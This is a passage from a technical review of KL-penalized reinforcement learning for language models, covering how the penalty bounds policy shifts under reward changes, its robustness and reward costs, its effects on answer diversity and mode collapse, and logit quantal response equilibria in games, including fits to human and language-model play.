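where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which is close to its argument when that is small and never exceeds 1. Two responses whose odds start at exp(−ε/β) and end at exp(ε/β) reach the first bound exactly, so no better one holds in general. A change that raises every score equally has no effect at all, because only differences between responses matter.

Xu proves a similar bound for *entropy regularization*, which rewards a policy for spreading its choices. At each token, the total variation distance is at most ε/(2α(1−γ)), where α is the weight on entropy. An entropy bonus equals a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, apart from a constant, so α corresponds to β. The factor 1/(1−γ), which makes the bound 100 times looser at γ = 0.99, appears because Xu allows the reward for every token to be wrong by ε, and these errors add up along the response. The factor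 drops out if the reward scores the whole response once, because there is then only one possible error.

Xu mentions the KL penalty as a way to break ties toward the starting model but proves continuity only for entropy regularization. The proof also covers the KL penalty, because adding a reference model is equivalent to adding β · log π_ref to the rewards, and this term is the same before and after the reward changes, so it doesn't affect the size of the change. "Tie-breaker" is a slightly misleading name for the penalty, since it doesn't pick a winner among tied responses.

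### The example under a changed reward

Shifting each reward by 0.15 in A's favor raises A's reward from 1.0 to 1.15 and lowers B's from 1.2 to 1.05. The best penalized policy changes as follows.

| β | P(B) before | P(B) after | Fall | Bound, tanh(ε/2β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.234 | 0.184 | 0.049 | 0.075 |
| 0.1 | 0.649 | 0.084 | 0.565 | 0.635 |
| 0.02 | 0.9998 | 0.0017 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

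At β = 0.02 the policy reverses almost as completely as it would with no penalty. At β = 1 it barely moves, but even before the reward changed, it favored B only slightly more than the reference did.

A shift of this size is a modest error for a reward model. On the log-odds scale of pairwise comparisons, it lowers the implied share of labelers who prefer B from 55% to 47.5%. Two reward models fitted to different samples of labelers could easily differ by this much on a close comparison. At β = 0.1, that difference changes how often the trained policy gives B from about two-thirds of the time to one time in twelve.

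### How large β has to be

The bound guarantees that no more than a tenth of the probability moves only if the error in the reward, ε, is at most about β/5. At ε = 1.1β, it allows half the probability to move. The bound therefore guarantees little unless β is at least comparable to ε.

Most published settings fall short of this. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the β of 0.04 that *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* treats as typical guarantees movement below a tenth only for reward errors up to 0.008. Xu's coefficient of 0.001 does so only for errors up to 0.0002, measured in normalized rewards, where responses typically differ by about 1. GLM-5's reasoning training uses no penalty, so no such bound applies. A very small penalty may still help in other ways, but it guarantees almost no stability when the reward changes.

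A policy can be stable even when the guarantee is empty. When a checker gives 1 to right answers and 0 to wrong ones, the gap is too wide for small errors to reverse, with or without a penalty. Correct solutions tie, and any β above zero keeps them in the reference's proportions as long as the checker scores them equally. This weakens Xu's argument that all-or-nothing rewards make the cliffs more severe. The danger is that the checker misgrades an answer, which is an error of 1 rather than a small one, or that a graded term, such as a style score, separates solutions the checker scores equally.

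A KL penalty strong enough to limit the effect of unwanted changes to the reward also limits the effect of wanted ones. In the length-control method, missing the target length by 100 tokens lowers the reward by 0.03. At β = 0.001, this difference multiplies the odds of a response of the right length, relative to an otherwise equal one that misses by 100 tokens, by about ten trillion. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by only 1.35, so developers would need a much larger length term to get the same control.

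### Optimal for a worst-case reward

Related theory keeps the policy fixed and considers what return it would get under a different reward. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) proves that maximizing a regularized objective has the same value as a problem with an imaginary adversary. The adversary replaces the reward r with another reward r′ to make the best attainable result as low as possible, but incurs a penalty for departing from r. For entropy regularization, the penalty grows exponentially with the size of the cut in reward divided by β. The policy that maximizes the regularized objective is also optimal, without regularization, for the adversary's chosen reward.

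Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turn the price into a budget and allow any reference policy. If Δ(y) is the amount by which the adversary cuts the reward of response y, with negative values for increases, the budget is

Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

Under any changed reward within this budget, a policy's expected reward is then at least the value of its penalized objective under the original reward. This follows from the formula for the best attainable objective. With Δ in place of the reward, the formula gives the maximum of E[Δ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) as β times the log of the sum above, and the budget keeps that log at or below zero. The expected cut, E[Δ], is therefore at most the policy's penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

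At β = 0.1, the adversary's best move against π* is to cut B's reward by 0.118 and raise A's by 0.082. Both responses then earn 1.082, the value of the penalized objective. The cut to each response's reward equals its penalty, β · log(π*/π_ref), which is negative for A. The adversary's rewards are therefore the same as the net rewards, which are equal at the optimum. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, had already proved this for single decisions with a reference policy. They point out that leaving an opponent indifferent between its options is characteristic of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

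Because of this indifference, being "optimal for a worst-case reward" does not single out π*. When both responses earn 1.082, every policy is optimal, including one that always answers A. But π* has a higher guaranteed minimum reward than any other policy. A policy that always answers B is guaranteed only 1.039, because the adversary can cut B's reward by up to 0.161 if it raises A's far enough, and a policy that never answers A gains nothing from that increase.

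The budget also limits which errors the guarantee covers. It doesn't cover a proxy that overrates every response, because cutting every reward at once would push the sum above 1. The adversary can cut the reward of any one response by at most β · log(1/π_ref(y)). At β = 0.1, that is 0.022 for A, which the reference usually gives, and 1.38 for a response it gives once in a million times. The guarantee therefore covers larger errors on responses that are less likely under the reference.

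A weaker penalty gives a higher guaranteed minimum, but over a smaller range of reward changes. For the shifts of 0.15 against B, the sum is within the budget at β = 1 (0.92), slightly over it at β = 0.1 (1.07), and far over it at β = 0.02 (362). At β = 0.02, the policy's guaranteed minimum is 1.168, but it earns only 1.050 under the changed reward.

When the penalty is a divergence from a normalized reference, the policy's robustness guarantee always covers the unchanged reward, and a stronger penalty covers more changes. An earlier analysis seemed to show the opposite. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that training with an entropy bonus optimizes a bound on a robust objective, though it cautions that the set of covered rewards is "not always simple" and that the weight on entropy still has to be chosen. Brekelmans and colleagues note that its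 plots suggest such a policy isn't robust even to the reward it trained on, and that more regularization may reduce robustness. They attribute this to using entropy instead of a divergence. Both give the same best policy, but their objectives differ by a constant, and the guarantee depends on the objective's exact value.

Husain and colleagues tried the idea on two simulated control tasks. In one, a program learned to swing up a pendulum using a training reward that added a random bonus, averaging 5, in states where the true reward was −5 or below. They measured the true reward over 1,000 episodes. Some entropy regularization did better than none, but a weight of 1 hurt performance. The pattern was the same for a simulated running robot, whose performance declined at a weight of 2.5. These tasks have no pretrained reference, and the bonuses weren't the adversary's worst case, so the results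 illustrate the theory more than they test it.

### Where the bounds stop

These bounds all concern exact optima, but training runs stop short of them. The shortfall identity accounts for this. If a run ends with an objective value s below the maximum, its KL divergence from the optimum is s/β, and Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to √(s/(2β)). At β = 0.1, a shortfall of 0.002 allows up to a tenth of the probability to be misplaced. Two runs on slightly different rewards could each be off by this much, on top of the distance between their optima. At β = 0.001, the same shortfall raises the limit to 1, which rules out no distance, so a run may nearly maximize the objective and still behave very differently from the best policy.

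The bounds also assume that training can set the probabilities for one prompt without affecting another. In that case, a modified safety reward would change behavior only on safety prompts. Xu found shifts on human-value benchmarks too, and suggests this happens because the model blends its rewards according to context. But a network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update for one class of prompts can change its answers to another even without blending.

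Finally, Xu presents the theorems as a formal basis for sudden changes in behavior after minor changes to the reward model or the prompt, but they hold the prompt fixed and vary only the reward. When a user rewords a question, the reference probabilities and the rewards both change. The best policy's log-odds of B against A then move by the change in the reference's log-odds plus 1/β times the change in the reward gap. The theory limits neither change. Suppose a reward model scores B 0.2 above A under one wording and 0.1 below A under another. At β = 0.1, the best policy gives B 65% of the time for the first wording and 8% for the second, even if the reference probabilities are the same for both.

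## What the penalty costs in reward and in range of answers

A policy that barely changes when the reward changes also gets less than the maximum original reward. In the running example, the reference averages a reward of 1.04, a policy that always answers B gets 1.2, and the best penalized policy falls between the two. The size of the shortfall depends on β and on how likely the reference was to give the best response. The penalty can also affect the variety of answers, which an average reward doesn't measure.

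### A ceiling on the lost reward

Let y* be the response with the highest reward. One available policy is to give y* every time. Its expected reward is r(y*) and its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/π_ref(y*)), so its penalized objective is r(y*) − β · log(1/π_ref(y*)). Since π* maximizes the objective, it must do at least as well:

E[r] − β · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ r(y*) − β · log(1/π_ref(y*))

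where the average runs over π*. The KL term is never negative, so dropping it can only make the left side larger. Rearranging gives

r(y*) − E[r] ≤ β · log(1/π_ref(y*))

If the reference is uniform over n options, π_ref(y*) is 1/n and the ceiling becomes β · log n. With ten options, the policy loses at most about 2.3β in reward. In the running example, the reference gives B a probability of 0.2, so the ceiling is β · log 5.

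| β | Ceiling, β · log 5 | Reward actually lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.609 | 0.153 |
| 0.1 | 0.161 | 0.070 |
| 0.02 | 0.032 | 0.00004 |

The reference loses 0.16, and π* never earns less than the reference, so π* can lose at most 0.16. The ceiling therefore adds information only when β is below about 0.1. These losses are in proxy reward, and when the proxy is wrong, giving up some of it can improve the true reward.

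The ceiling on lost reward, β log(1/π_ref), can be very high for long answers. Suppose one 400-token proof earns a reward of 1, every other answer earns 0, and the reference gives each token of the proof a probability of 0.9. Then log(1/π_ref) for the whole proof is 42.1. At β = 0.04 the ceiling is 1.69, more than the entire range of the reward, and the policy loses nearly all of the reward because it produces the proof about once in 28 million attempts. At β = 0.025 it produces the proof 10% of the time and loses 0.90, against a ceiling of 1.05. At β = 0.02 it produces the proof more than 99.9% of the time.

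The loss is usually smaller on real problems, because many wordings of a proof pass the same check. When several responses tie for the highest reward, the same argument applies to a policy that chooses among them in proportion to their reference probabilities, with the total of those probabilities replacing π_ref(y*). If one in a thousand of the reference's responses is a passing proof, the ceiling on the loss at β = 0.04 is 0.28, and the actual loss is negligible.

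The reverse calculation gives the divergence that a given accuracy requires. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards of 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference is correct with probability A, a policy that is correct with some higher probability μ must have a divergence of at least

μ · log(μ/A) + (1 − μ) · log[(1 − μ)/(1 − A)]

and π* attains this minimum. Starting from a reference that is right 10% of the time, 90% accuracy takes 1.76 nats and perfect accuracy takes 2.30. Starting from one right answer in a thousand, the figures are 5.89 and 6.91. No other policy reaches the same accuracy while staying closer to the reference. The divergence of π* also never exceeds log(1/A), however small β becomes.

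### Ties keep the reference's odds

The odds between any two responses follow the same pattern as those of B against A:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp(Δ/β)

where Δ is the reward of y₁ minus the reward of y₂. Equal rewards, as noted earlier, leave the reference's odds unchanged. Suppose the reference solves a geometry problem 10% of the time, and 99 of every 100 correct solutions use algebra while one uses a diagram. Training with a checker raises the share of correct solutions, but diagrams remain 1% of the correct ones at every β.

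*SAGE* (2026) criticizes penalized training for neglecting rare but correct answers in this way. At the exact optimum, the criticism applies only to the ratio of diagram to algebra solutions, which stays the same. As accuracy approaches 100%, both kinds become almost ten times as common, with diagram solutions growing from 0.1% of all responses to nearly 1%.

The two methods would be equally common if diagrams earned β · log 99, or about 4.6β, more reward. That gap is 0.46 at β = 0.1 and 0.0046 at β = 0.001, so when the penalty is weak, a small difference in reward can change which method dominates. If a style score favored diagrams by 0.01, then at β = 0.001 it would multiply their odds by about 22,000, and more than 99% of correct solutions would use a diagram.

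### When a split opinion becomes near-unanimous

A preference for algebra may be harmless on a geometry problem. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) consider prompts where people legitimately disagree. They argue that a model should then give each response in proportion to people's preferences, which they call *preference matching*. The policy should be proportional to exp(r), where r is a reward fitted to pairwise comparisons.

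Suppose 51% of labelers prefer one response and 49% prefer another. A policy trained without a penalty always gives the first response. At β = 1, the trained policy multiplies the reference's odds by the labelers' odds, so an even reference reproduces the 51–49 split. But if the reference favors either response 99 to 1, the policy gives that response about 99% of the time, even if most labelers prefer the other. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this distortion *preference collapse*, and it occurs even when the reward model represents the labelers perfectly.

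A small β also makes the tuned model's answers nearly unanimous, because it raises the labelers' odds to the power 1/β. Even if the reference model is evenly split between two answers, a 51% preference among labelers becomes a 60% preference in the tuned model at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided reference models are by generating two responses to each prompt and comparing their probabilities, using the open models Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The reference model usually put nearly all the weight on one response of the pair, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. The researchers suspect response length is the cause, since each additional token multiplies a response's probability by a number below 1.

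If length is the reason, the measurement is weak evidence about opinions. Suppose a reference model, when prompted to suggest a drink, recommends coffee half the time, always in the same sentence, and tea the other half, in 500 equally likely sentences. The coffee sentence is then 500 times as likely as any one tea sentence, even though the model recommends the two drinks equally often.

The proposed correction works backward from the desired policy to the penalty that would produce it. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL term with an unknown function R of a response's own probability, so that training maximizes the sum of π(y) · [r(y) + R(π(y))]. At the maximum, r + R(π) + π · R′(π) has the same value for every response. Preference matching requires r to equal log π plus a constant. Substituting this and differentiating gives

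π · R″(π) + 2R′(π) + 1/π = 0

whose solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over responses, this is the policy's entropy, so the correction is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1, equivalent to a KL penalty at β = 1 toward a uniform reference.

With a uniform reference over text, the upper limit on lost reward is very large. OPT-1.3B has a vocabulary of 50,272 tokens, so for 100-token responses log n is about 1,083, and at β = 1 the policy could lose up to that many units of reward. In practice, the corrected objective produced unnatural text. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model. For OPT-1.3B, it was 2,344 with the correction and about 7 with the ordinary KL penalty. The difference was much smaller for Llama-2-7B, at 7.15 with the correction and 5.48 with the ordinary penalty.

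They then restricted the entropy bonus to responses whose reference probability exceeds a threshold and kept the KL penalty for the rest. They measured the remaining mismatch by the KL divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of responses, which is zero for a perfect match. The restricted version lowered this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, still far from a perfect match.

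Preference matching over individual texts can also create the imbalance it is meant to prevent. Suppose labelers like 501 drink suggestions equally, and 500 of them recommend tea. A preference-matching policy gives each sentence the same probability, so it recommends tea 99.8% of the time. The ordinary KL penalty would keep the reference's even split between tea and the other drink. Which method represents people better depends on whether the reference is biased in its opinions or only in how many ways it words them.

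### Why a small β can still narrow the answers

*Mode collapse* means that a model settles on one or a few answers when many would do. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that a KL penalty prevents it, because the best penalized policy gives every response the reference could produce a positive probability. The proof is correct, but it rules out only probabilities of exactly zero. At β = 0.001, if two responses are equally likely under the reference and one scores 0.1 lower, the lower-scoring one becomes less likely than the other by a factor of exp(100), or about 10⁴³, so no user would ever see it.

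GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They argue that the penalized objective often has a narrow optimum, so a run that collapses may have optimized its objective correctly. They note that a weak penalty turns small reward gaps into huge differences in probability, and that when answers earn equal rewards, the reference model's bias among those answers remains.

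Among responses with equal rewards, the optimum π* keeps the reference's relative probabilities. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows that as β approaches zero, π* approaches the *filtered model*, which is the reference restricted to correct responses. In one of its examples, the reference gives three correct responses probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18, and two wrong ones share the remaining half. The filtered model gives the correct responses 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so it is perfectly accurate and keeps all of the reference's variety among correct answers. At β = 0, the objective no longer favors the filtered model over a policy that always repeats one correct response, because both earn the same reward.

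A network may be unable to represent the filtered model, in which case a small β can push it toward a much narrower range of responses. Suppose one policy always gives the same correct response, which had a probability of 5% under the reference model, so its divergence is 3.0 nats. Another policy spreads its probability over many correct responses but makes mistakes 10% of the time, and its divergence is 1.0 nat. Once β falls below 0.05, the narrow policy's extra accuracy of 0.1 outweighs the penalty on its extra 2.0 nats. A model that writes token by token can easily memorize one answer, but to reproduce the right proportions across all correct answers, it must coordinate its choices at every point where the answers branch.

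The same paper illustrates this with a tiny language of three tokens and sequences of length three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes 9 of the 27 sequences correct, and the reference is correct about 35% of the time. The trained model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one, so it can't represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on the three sequences in which all tokens are the same, whereas the filtered model puts 49% on the other six correct sequences. At β = 0.1, training put 97% on a single sequence.

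The last stage of this collapse must be a failure of the optimizer, because the model can represent a policy that scores higher at every β above zero. That policy divides its probability among the three repeated-token sequences in the reference's proportions, so it is just as accurate as a policy that gives a single sequence, and closer to the reference. The paper reports a related problem with an unrestricted model that could represent the filtered model exactly. That model also collapsed when training began directly at a small β, but much less when training started from a solution found at a moderate β.

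The experiment also shows how much accuracy a restricted model can lose by preserving variety. The version of the restricted model π that best covered the filtered model p, as measured by the forward divergence KL(p ‖ π), was correct only 39% of the time, barely better than the reference. The paper describes its account of collapse as a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee, and an experiment on a 27-sequence language can't show how large the effect is in a real model.

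The 2026 version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* proposes a remedy that raises the reward of correct but unlikely responses just enough to make them as probable as a common correct one. By the odds formula, the increase needed is β times the log of the ratio between their reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues report more diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules. But the adjustment equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, so a method with many possible wordings would appear much more often than a method with few.

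Another remedy is to change the divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) attributes the loss of multi-attempt accuracy to the standard KL(π ‖ π_ref), often called the reverse KL. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, that paper found that the forward KL or a related measure improved both single-attempt and multi-attempt accuracy. Changing the divergence does not remove the reference's bias between equally rewarded responses, as Xiao and colleagues show for a broad family of divergences. With a forward KL penalty, for instance, the best policy is β · π_ref(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities add up to one, so equally rewarded responses keep the reference's odds. Any gain in variety among correct answers must therefore come from the path training takes or from what the network can represent.

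### Strong and weak starting models

If the reference model determines which correct answers the model still gives after training, the same penalty should help some models and hinder others. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*. They trained a one-layer transformer to find paths between pairs of nodes in a random 100-node graph, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise.

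Without a penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, but the variety of its paths kept falling afterward. Eventually, 100 samples for the same pair produced only one distinct path, and further training lowered accuracy on new pairs. With a penalty, the model kept producing many different paths but was less accurate on the training pairs. Larger values of β gave more variety and less accuracy.

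Wang and colleagues prove that when penalized training converges, the probability of each possible next node is either zero or proportional to the reference's probability times exp(p/β), where p is the chance that a path through that node turns out valid. This is the logit rule again, with the chance of eventual success as the reward. At β = 0.2, a next node that always leads to a valid path gains a factor of 148 over nodes that never do. The trained model then chooses the good node 98% of the time if the reference gave it a probability of 30%, but only 13% of the time if the reference gave it 0.1%.

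They conclude that the penalty preserves variety and helps generalization when the starting model is already capable, but can hinder learning when the starting model is weak. They suggest that this explains why other studies of the penalty report conflicting results. Their main experiments varied the strength of the penalty but not the quality of the starting model, so the claimed difference between capable and weak models rests on the theorem.

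### A sweep of β on problems with many right answers

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) tested this more closely in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* by running the same small model on tasks where its starting abilities differed. Their benchmark, ModeBench, has five kinds of problem with several valid solutions each. A program checks whether a response is correct and identifies which solution it uses, so a change of wording doesn't count as variety. They measured variety as the probability that two correct responses to the same prompt use different solutions, and accuracy as pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts is correct.

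An all-or-nothing reward scores all correct solutions equally, yet training without a penalty still narrowed the range of solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in which a solution that starts out slightly more common is sampled more often, reinforced more often and so becomes more common still. They drew 16 responses per prompt, so a solution with a probability of 1% would appear in only 15% of the batches. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise traces the pressure toward fewer solutions to maximizing expected reward, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that developers have to tune carefully.

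Trained without a penalty, the open model Qwen2.5-0.5B ended with a variety score below 0.02 on all five tasks. The researchers added a penalty for moving away from the initial model, with its weight β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.04, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. They compared the results with a replay method that stores one example of each correct solution found during training and keeps training on all of them equally. Two of the tasks gave opposite results at β = 0.3.

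| Task and method | Variety | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan, penalty at β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan, replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR, penalty at β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR, replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

PantryPlan asks for a combination of ingredients that meets nutritional targets. An answer is six binary digits, one for each ingredient, so even a weak model can probably find valid answers easily. The initial model's variety score was already 0.91, and the penalty preserved it. The penalty didn't reduce accuracy either. Two baseline runs without it averaged a pass@8 of only 0.531.

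On MathIR, which asks for algebraic solutions and distinguishes them by their steps, the corresponding baseline pass@8 was 0.460, and the strong penalty cut it by more than half. The odds formula may explain the drop. At β = 0.3, the odds of a correct response over a wrong one increase by a factor of exp(1/0.3), or about 28. If the initial model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, the best penalized policy solves it about 3% of the time, which gives a pass@8 of 0.20. This is close to the measured figure, although real problems vary in difficulty and the run may have stopped short of its optimum. The penalty left more variety than replay on MathIR, but only among the few correct answers that remained.

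On graph coloring, no tested β matched replay's combination of accuracy and variety, while on the Python tasks the initial model's answers were varied enough for the penalty to do better. These differences fit Wang and colleagues' argument, but the tasks also differ in length and format, and the sweep covered only one small model. Replay can preserve only solutions that were sampled during training, while the penalty can also protect unsampled ones if the reference model gives them some probability.

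A more accurate reference model may not give more varied answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried to color each of 128 harder graphs eight times. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but the eight attempts at each graph produced only 1.16 distinct colorings on average. If developers used such a model as the reference for further training, a strong penalty would preserve both its accuracy and its narrow range of answers.

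## When the reward depends on what others do

In the examples so far, the reward for a response did not depend on what any policy did. In self-play, where a model trains against copies of itself, the reward for a move depends on how the opponent plays, and the opponent is learning too. The same happens when a judge compares two models' answers and rewards the winner. A small change in one policy changes the other's reward, and the other's adjustment then changes the first policy's reward. The earlier bounds on how far the best policy moves cover only one step of this loop.

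### Quantal response equilibrium

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, applied the logit rule to players who face one another. In a *quantal response equilibrium* (QRE), player i chooses action a with probability

π_i(a) = exp(λ · v_i(a)) / Σ_b exp(λ · v_i(b))

where v_i(a) is the expected payoff of a against what the other players actually do, mistakes included. Their probabilities follow from the same formula, so all the equations have to hold at once. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that a solution always exists. At λ = 0 everyone chooses at random, and as λ grows the solutions approach Nash equilibria. A KL penalty gives the same kind of equilibrium with λ = 1/β, except that each player's reference probabilities multiply the exponentials.

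### One equilibrium or several

Suppose a large group chooses between two messaging apps, and each app's payoff is the share of the group using it. If the first app leads by m (its share minus the other's), the payoff gap is also m, and a logit response turns the lead into tanh(λm/2). At λ = 1, a lead of 0.5 shrinks to 0.245, then to 0.122, and keeps shrinking toward zero. At λ = 3, even a tiny lead grows until 93% of the group uses one app. An even split is still an equilibrium, but so are 93–7 and 7–93. Wang (2026) shows in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points* that the extra equilibria of this game appear once λ exceeds 2.

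Below that value the logit response is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor. A contraction has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it from any starting point. Wang proves that when payoffs are linear in the probabilities, the response is a contraction whenever λ times the strength of the feedback is below 2. The strength is the largest possible ratio of a change in the payoffs to the change in the probabilities that causes it, ignoring changes that raise every payoff equally. If the product is 1, each round at least halves the distance to the equilibrium, so ten rounds cut it to less than a thousandth. Older proofs established contraction only for products below 1, because they used a bound on the sensitivity of logit probabilities that was twice as large as necessary.

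Even the improved guarantee requires heavy regularization, which Wang notes can stabilize a system merely by making its choices too random to follow rewards. In the app example, where payoffs range from 0 to 1, a single equilibrium requires β of at least 0.5, more than ten times the 0.04 typical in reasoning training.

The jumps that the penalty removed for a single policy can return when the penalty is weaker. Suppose that at λ = 3 the first app has 93% of the users, and the second then adds a feature worth a fixed bonus. If the bonus is 0.13, the first app keeps 83% of the users, but at 0.14 its majority is no longer an equilibrium and its share falls to 4%. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, describe a similar split in a game where output depends on the lower of two players' efforts. When λ is high, the game has one equilibrium in which both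 players nearly always work hard and another in which they hardly ever do, although each player earns about twice as much in the first.

Some games have a single equilibrium without a contraction. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) proves this for zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss, at every β above zero. For two players, suppose that p and q are both equilibria. Taking logarithms of the QRE formula and subtracting one equilibrium from the other leads to

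β · Σ_i [KL(p_i ‖ q_i) + KL(q_i ‖ p_i)] = U(p, p) + U(q, q) − U(p, q) − U(q, p)

where U(p, q) is the sum of both players' payoffs when the first plays as in p and the second as in q. In a zero-sum game every such sum is zero. The divergences must then be zero too, so p and q are the same. A reference policy cancels in the subtraction, so the argument also covers KL penalties.

But a unique equilibrium can be hard to reach. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a point from the other if the choices match and loses one if they differ. The only QRE is for both to play heads half the time. But if each player keeps responding to the other's latest policy at λ = 1.5, almost any starting point leads to a cycle in which each swings between 93% and 7% heads. Wang's condition covers this game only up to λ = 1. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, warns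 against computing QREs by repeated substitution. Turocy's software starts from random play at λ = 0 and follows the solution as λ rises.

### What a smooth response costs in a game

The economist Jack Ochs ran an experiment with an asymmetric version of matching pennies. The row player, who wants the choices to match, earns 1.114 cents if both play heads but 0.279 cents if both play tails. The column player earns 1.114 cents whenever the choices differ. Nobody loses money, so the game isn't zero-sum.

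In Nash equilibrium, the size of Row's prize for heads affects how Column plays but not how Row plays. Row has to keep Column indifferent between heads and tails, since otherwise Column would always choose the better one and Row could exploit that. Column's payoffs are symmetric, so Row plays heads half the time. To keep Row indifferent given this prize, Column plays heads only 20% of the time.

In a QRE, Row's own payoff does matter, as the equilibria that Turocy computed show. The payoffs follow from the probabilities.

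| | Row plays heads | Column plays heads | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1.5 | 0.608 | 0.411 | 0.342 | 0.579 |
| λ = 3.31 | 0.614 | 0.301 | 0.281 | 0.608 |
| Nash | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.223 | 0.557 |

For a single policy with a fixed reward, more precision never lowers the expected reward. In this game, though, Row does worse as both players become more precise, because Column gets better at avoiding heads. Both players earn more at either value of λ than in Nash equilibrium. Row still loses some reward at λ = 1.5, since always playing heads against Column's actual mix would earn 0.457. The previous section's ceiling on lost reward applies to this loss, because it holds for each player when the others' policies stay fixed. It doesn't limit how far the equilibrium as a whole can be from Nash.

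That distance can be large. Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment in which two sellers chose prices between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sold one unit, and the other had to match the lower price and sold only a fraction of a unit. Undercutting was always profitable, so the Nash price was 60 whatever the fraction. The average price was 68 when the fraction was 0.2, but 121 when it was 0.8. They attribute the difference to feedback. If one seller sometimes charges more, the other loses less by charging more too, so small departures from the best reply can raise both prices substantially.

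### How well the logit form fits people

In the third block of Ochs's experiment, rounds 33 to 48, Row players chose heads 61.0% of the time and Column players 30.2%. The QRE at λ = 3.31 predicts 61.4% and 30.1%. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted λ to those same rounds, but they fitted both frequencies with a single parameter. The QRE fits other rounds less well. In the first 16, Row players chose heads 52.7% of the time, while the best-fitting QRE, at λ = 1.85, predicts 61.6%. In the last four rounds, the best fit was Nash equilibrium.

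Some of this movement in λ could be noise. Turocy simulated 100 experiments of 50 plays each, with λ set to 1.5. The estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.17.

A more basic objection, raised by Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok in 2008, is that QRE can match any behavior in any game if the random errors in players' payoffs may have any distribution. Goeree and colleagues reply that the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed errors prevents this. Under that assumption, a player with two actions must choose the one with the higher expected payoff at least half the time. The objection matters little for a penalized policy at its optimum, because the training objective produces the logit form and the developers set β themselves.

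Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, reanalyzed twelve games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had run with human players, in which each player had two actions. The KL divergence from the observed pairs of actions to those predicted by the ordinary logit QRE averaged 0.0093, which is about the error of predicting 50% for something people do 57% of the time.

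The ordinary QRE treats the two players' choices as independent. Zhao and colleagues propose a variant that lets them be correlated, as if a mediator had privately recommended an action to each player. It allows players a limited gain from disobeying and picks the most spread-out distribution within those limits. The average divergence fell to 0.0040. This version has four fitted parameters per game, one for each action of each player, while the logit QRE has one. Zhao and colleagues tested both on the data used to fit them. A version with a single parameter reached 0.0072, so about 40% of the improvement came without extra parameters. Some of the correlation may come from how the data were combined, since averaging groups that play differently produces correlated totals even if the players in each group choose independently.

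### What λ means for a language model

Zhao and colleagues also collected 201,600 decisions in the same games from six deployments of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. When the models played one another, the logit QRE's average divergence was 0.243, about 26 times the human figure. The correlated version reduced this divergence by only 3%. The ordinary QRE fitted human-model pairs better than the correlated version did, but Zhao and colleagues had constructed those pairs by multiplying human and model frequencies, which makes the two choices independent by design.

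A fitted λ is also hard to interpret. Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, rechecked their earlier study of seven language models. In one of its games, each player receives a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims a number at least as high. The opponent can challenge the claim as a bluff. Among the five models with usable data, λ ranged from 0.53 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.11 for GPT-4o-mini.

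Pechon-Elkins and Chun caution that these values depend on the payoff units. If every payoff were ten times as large and the model played the same way, the fitted λ would be a tenth as large. The values also depend on the sampling temperature, which was 1.0 throughout. When the model chooses an action with a single token, sampling at T = 0.5 doubles the log-odds between the actions, so the same model would appear twice as precise.

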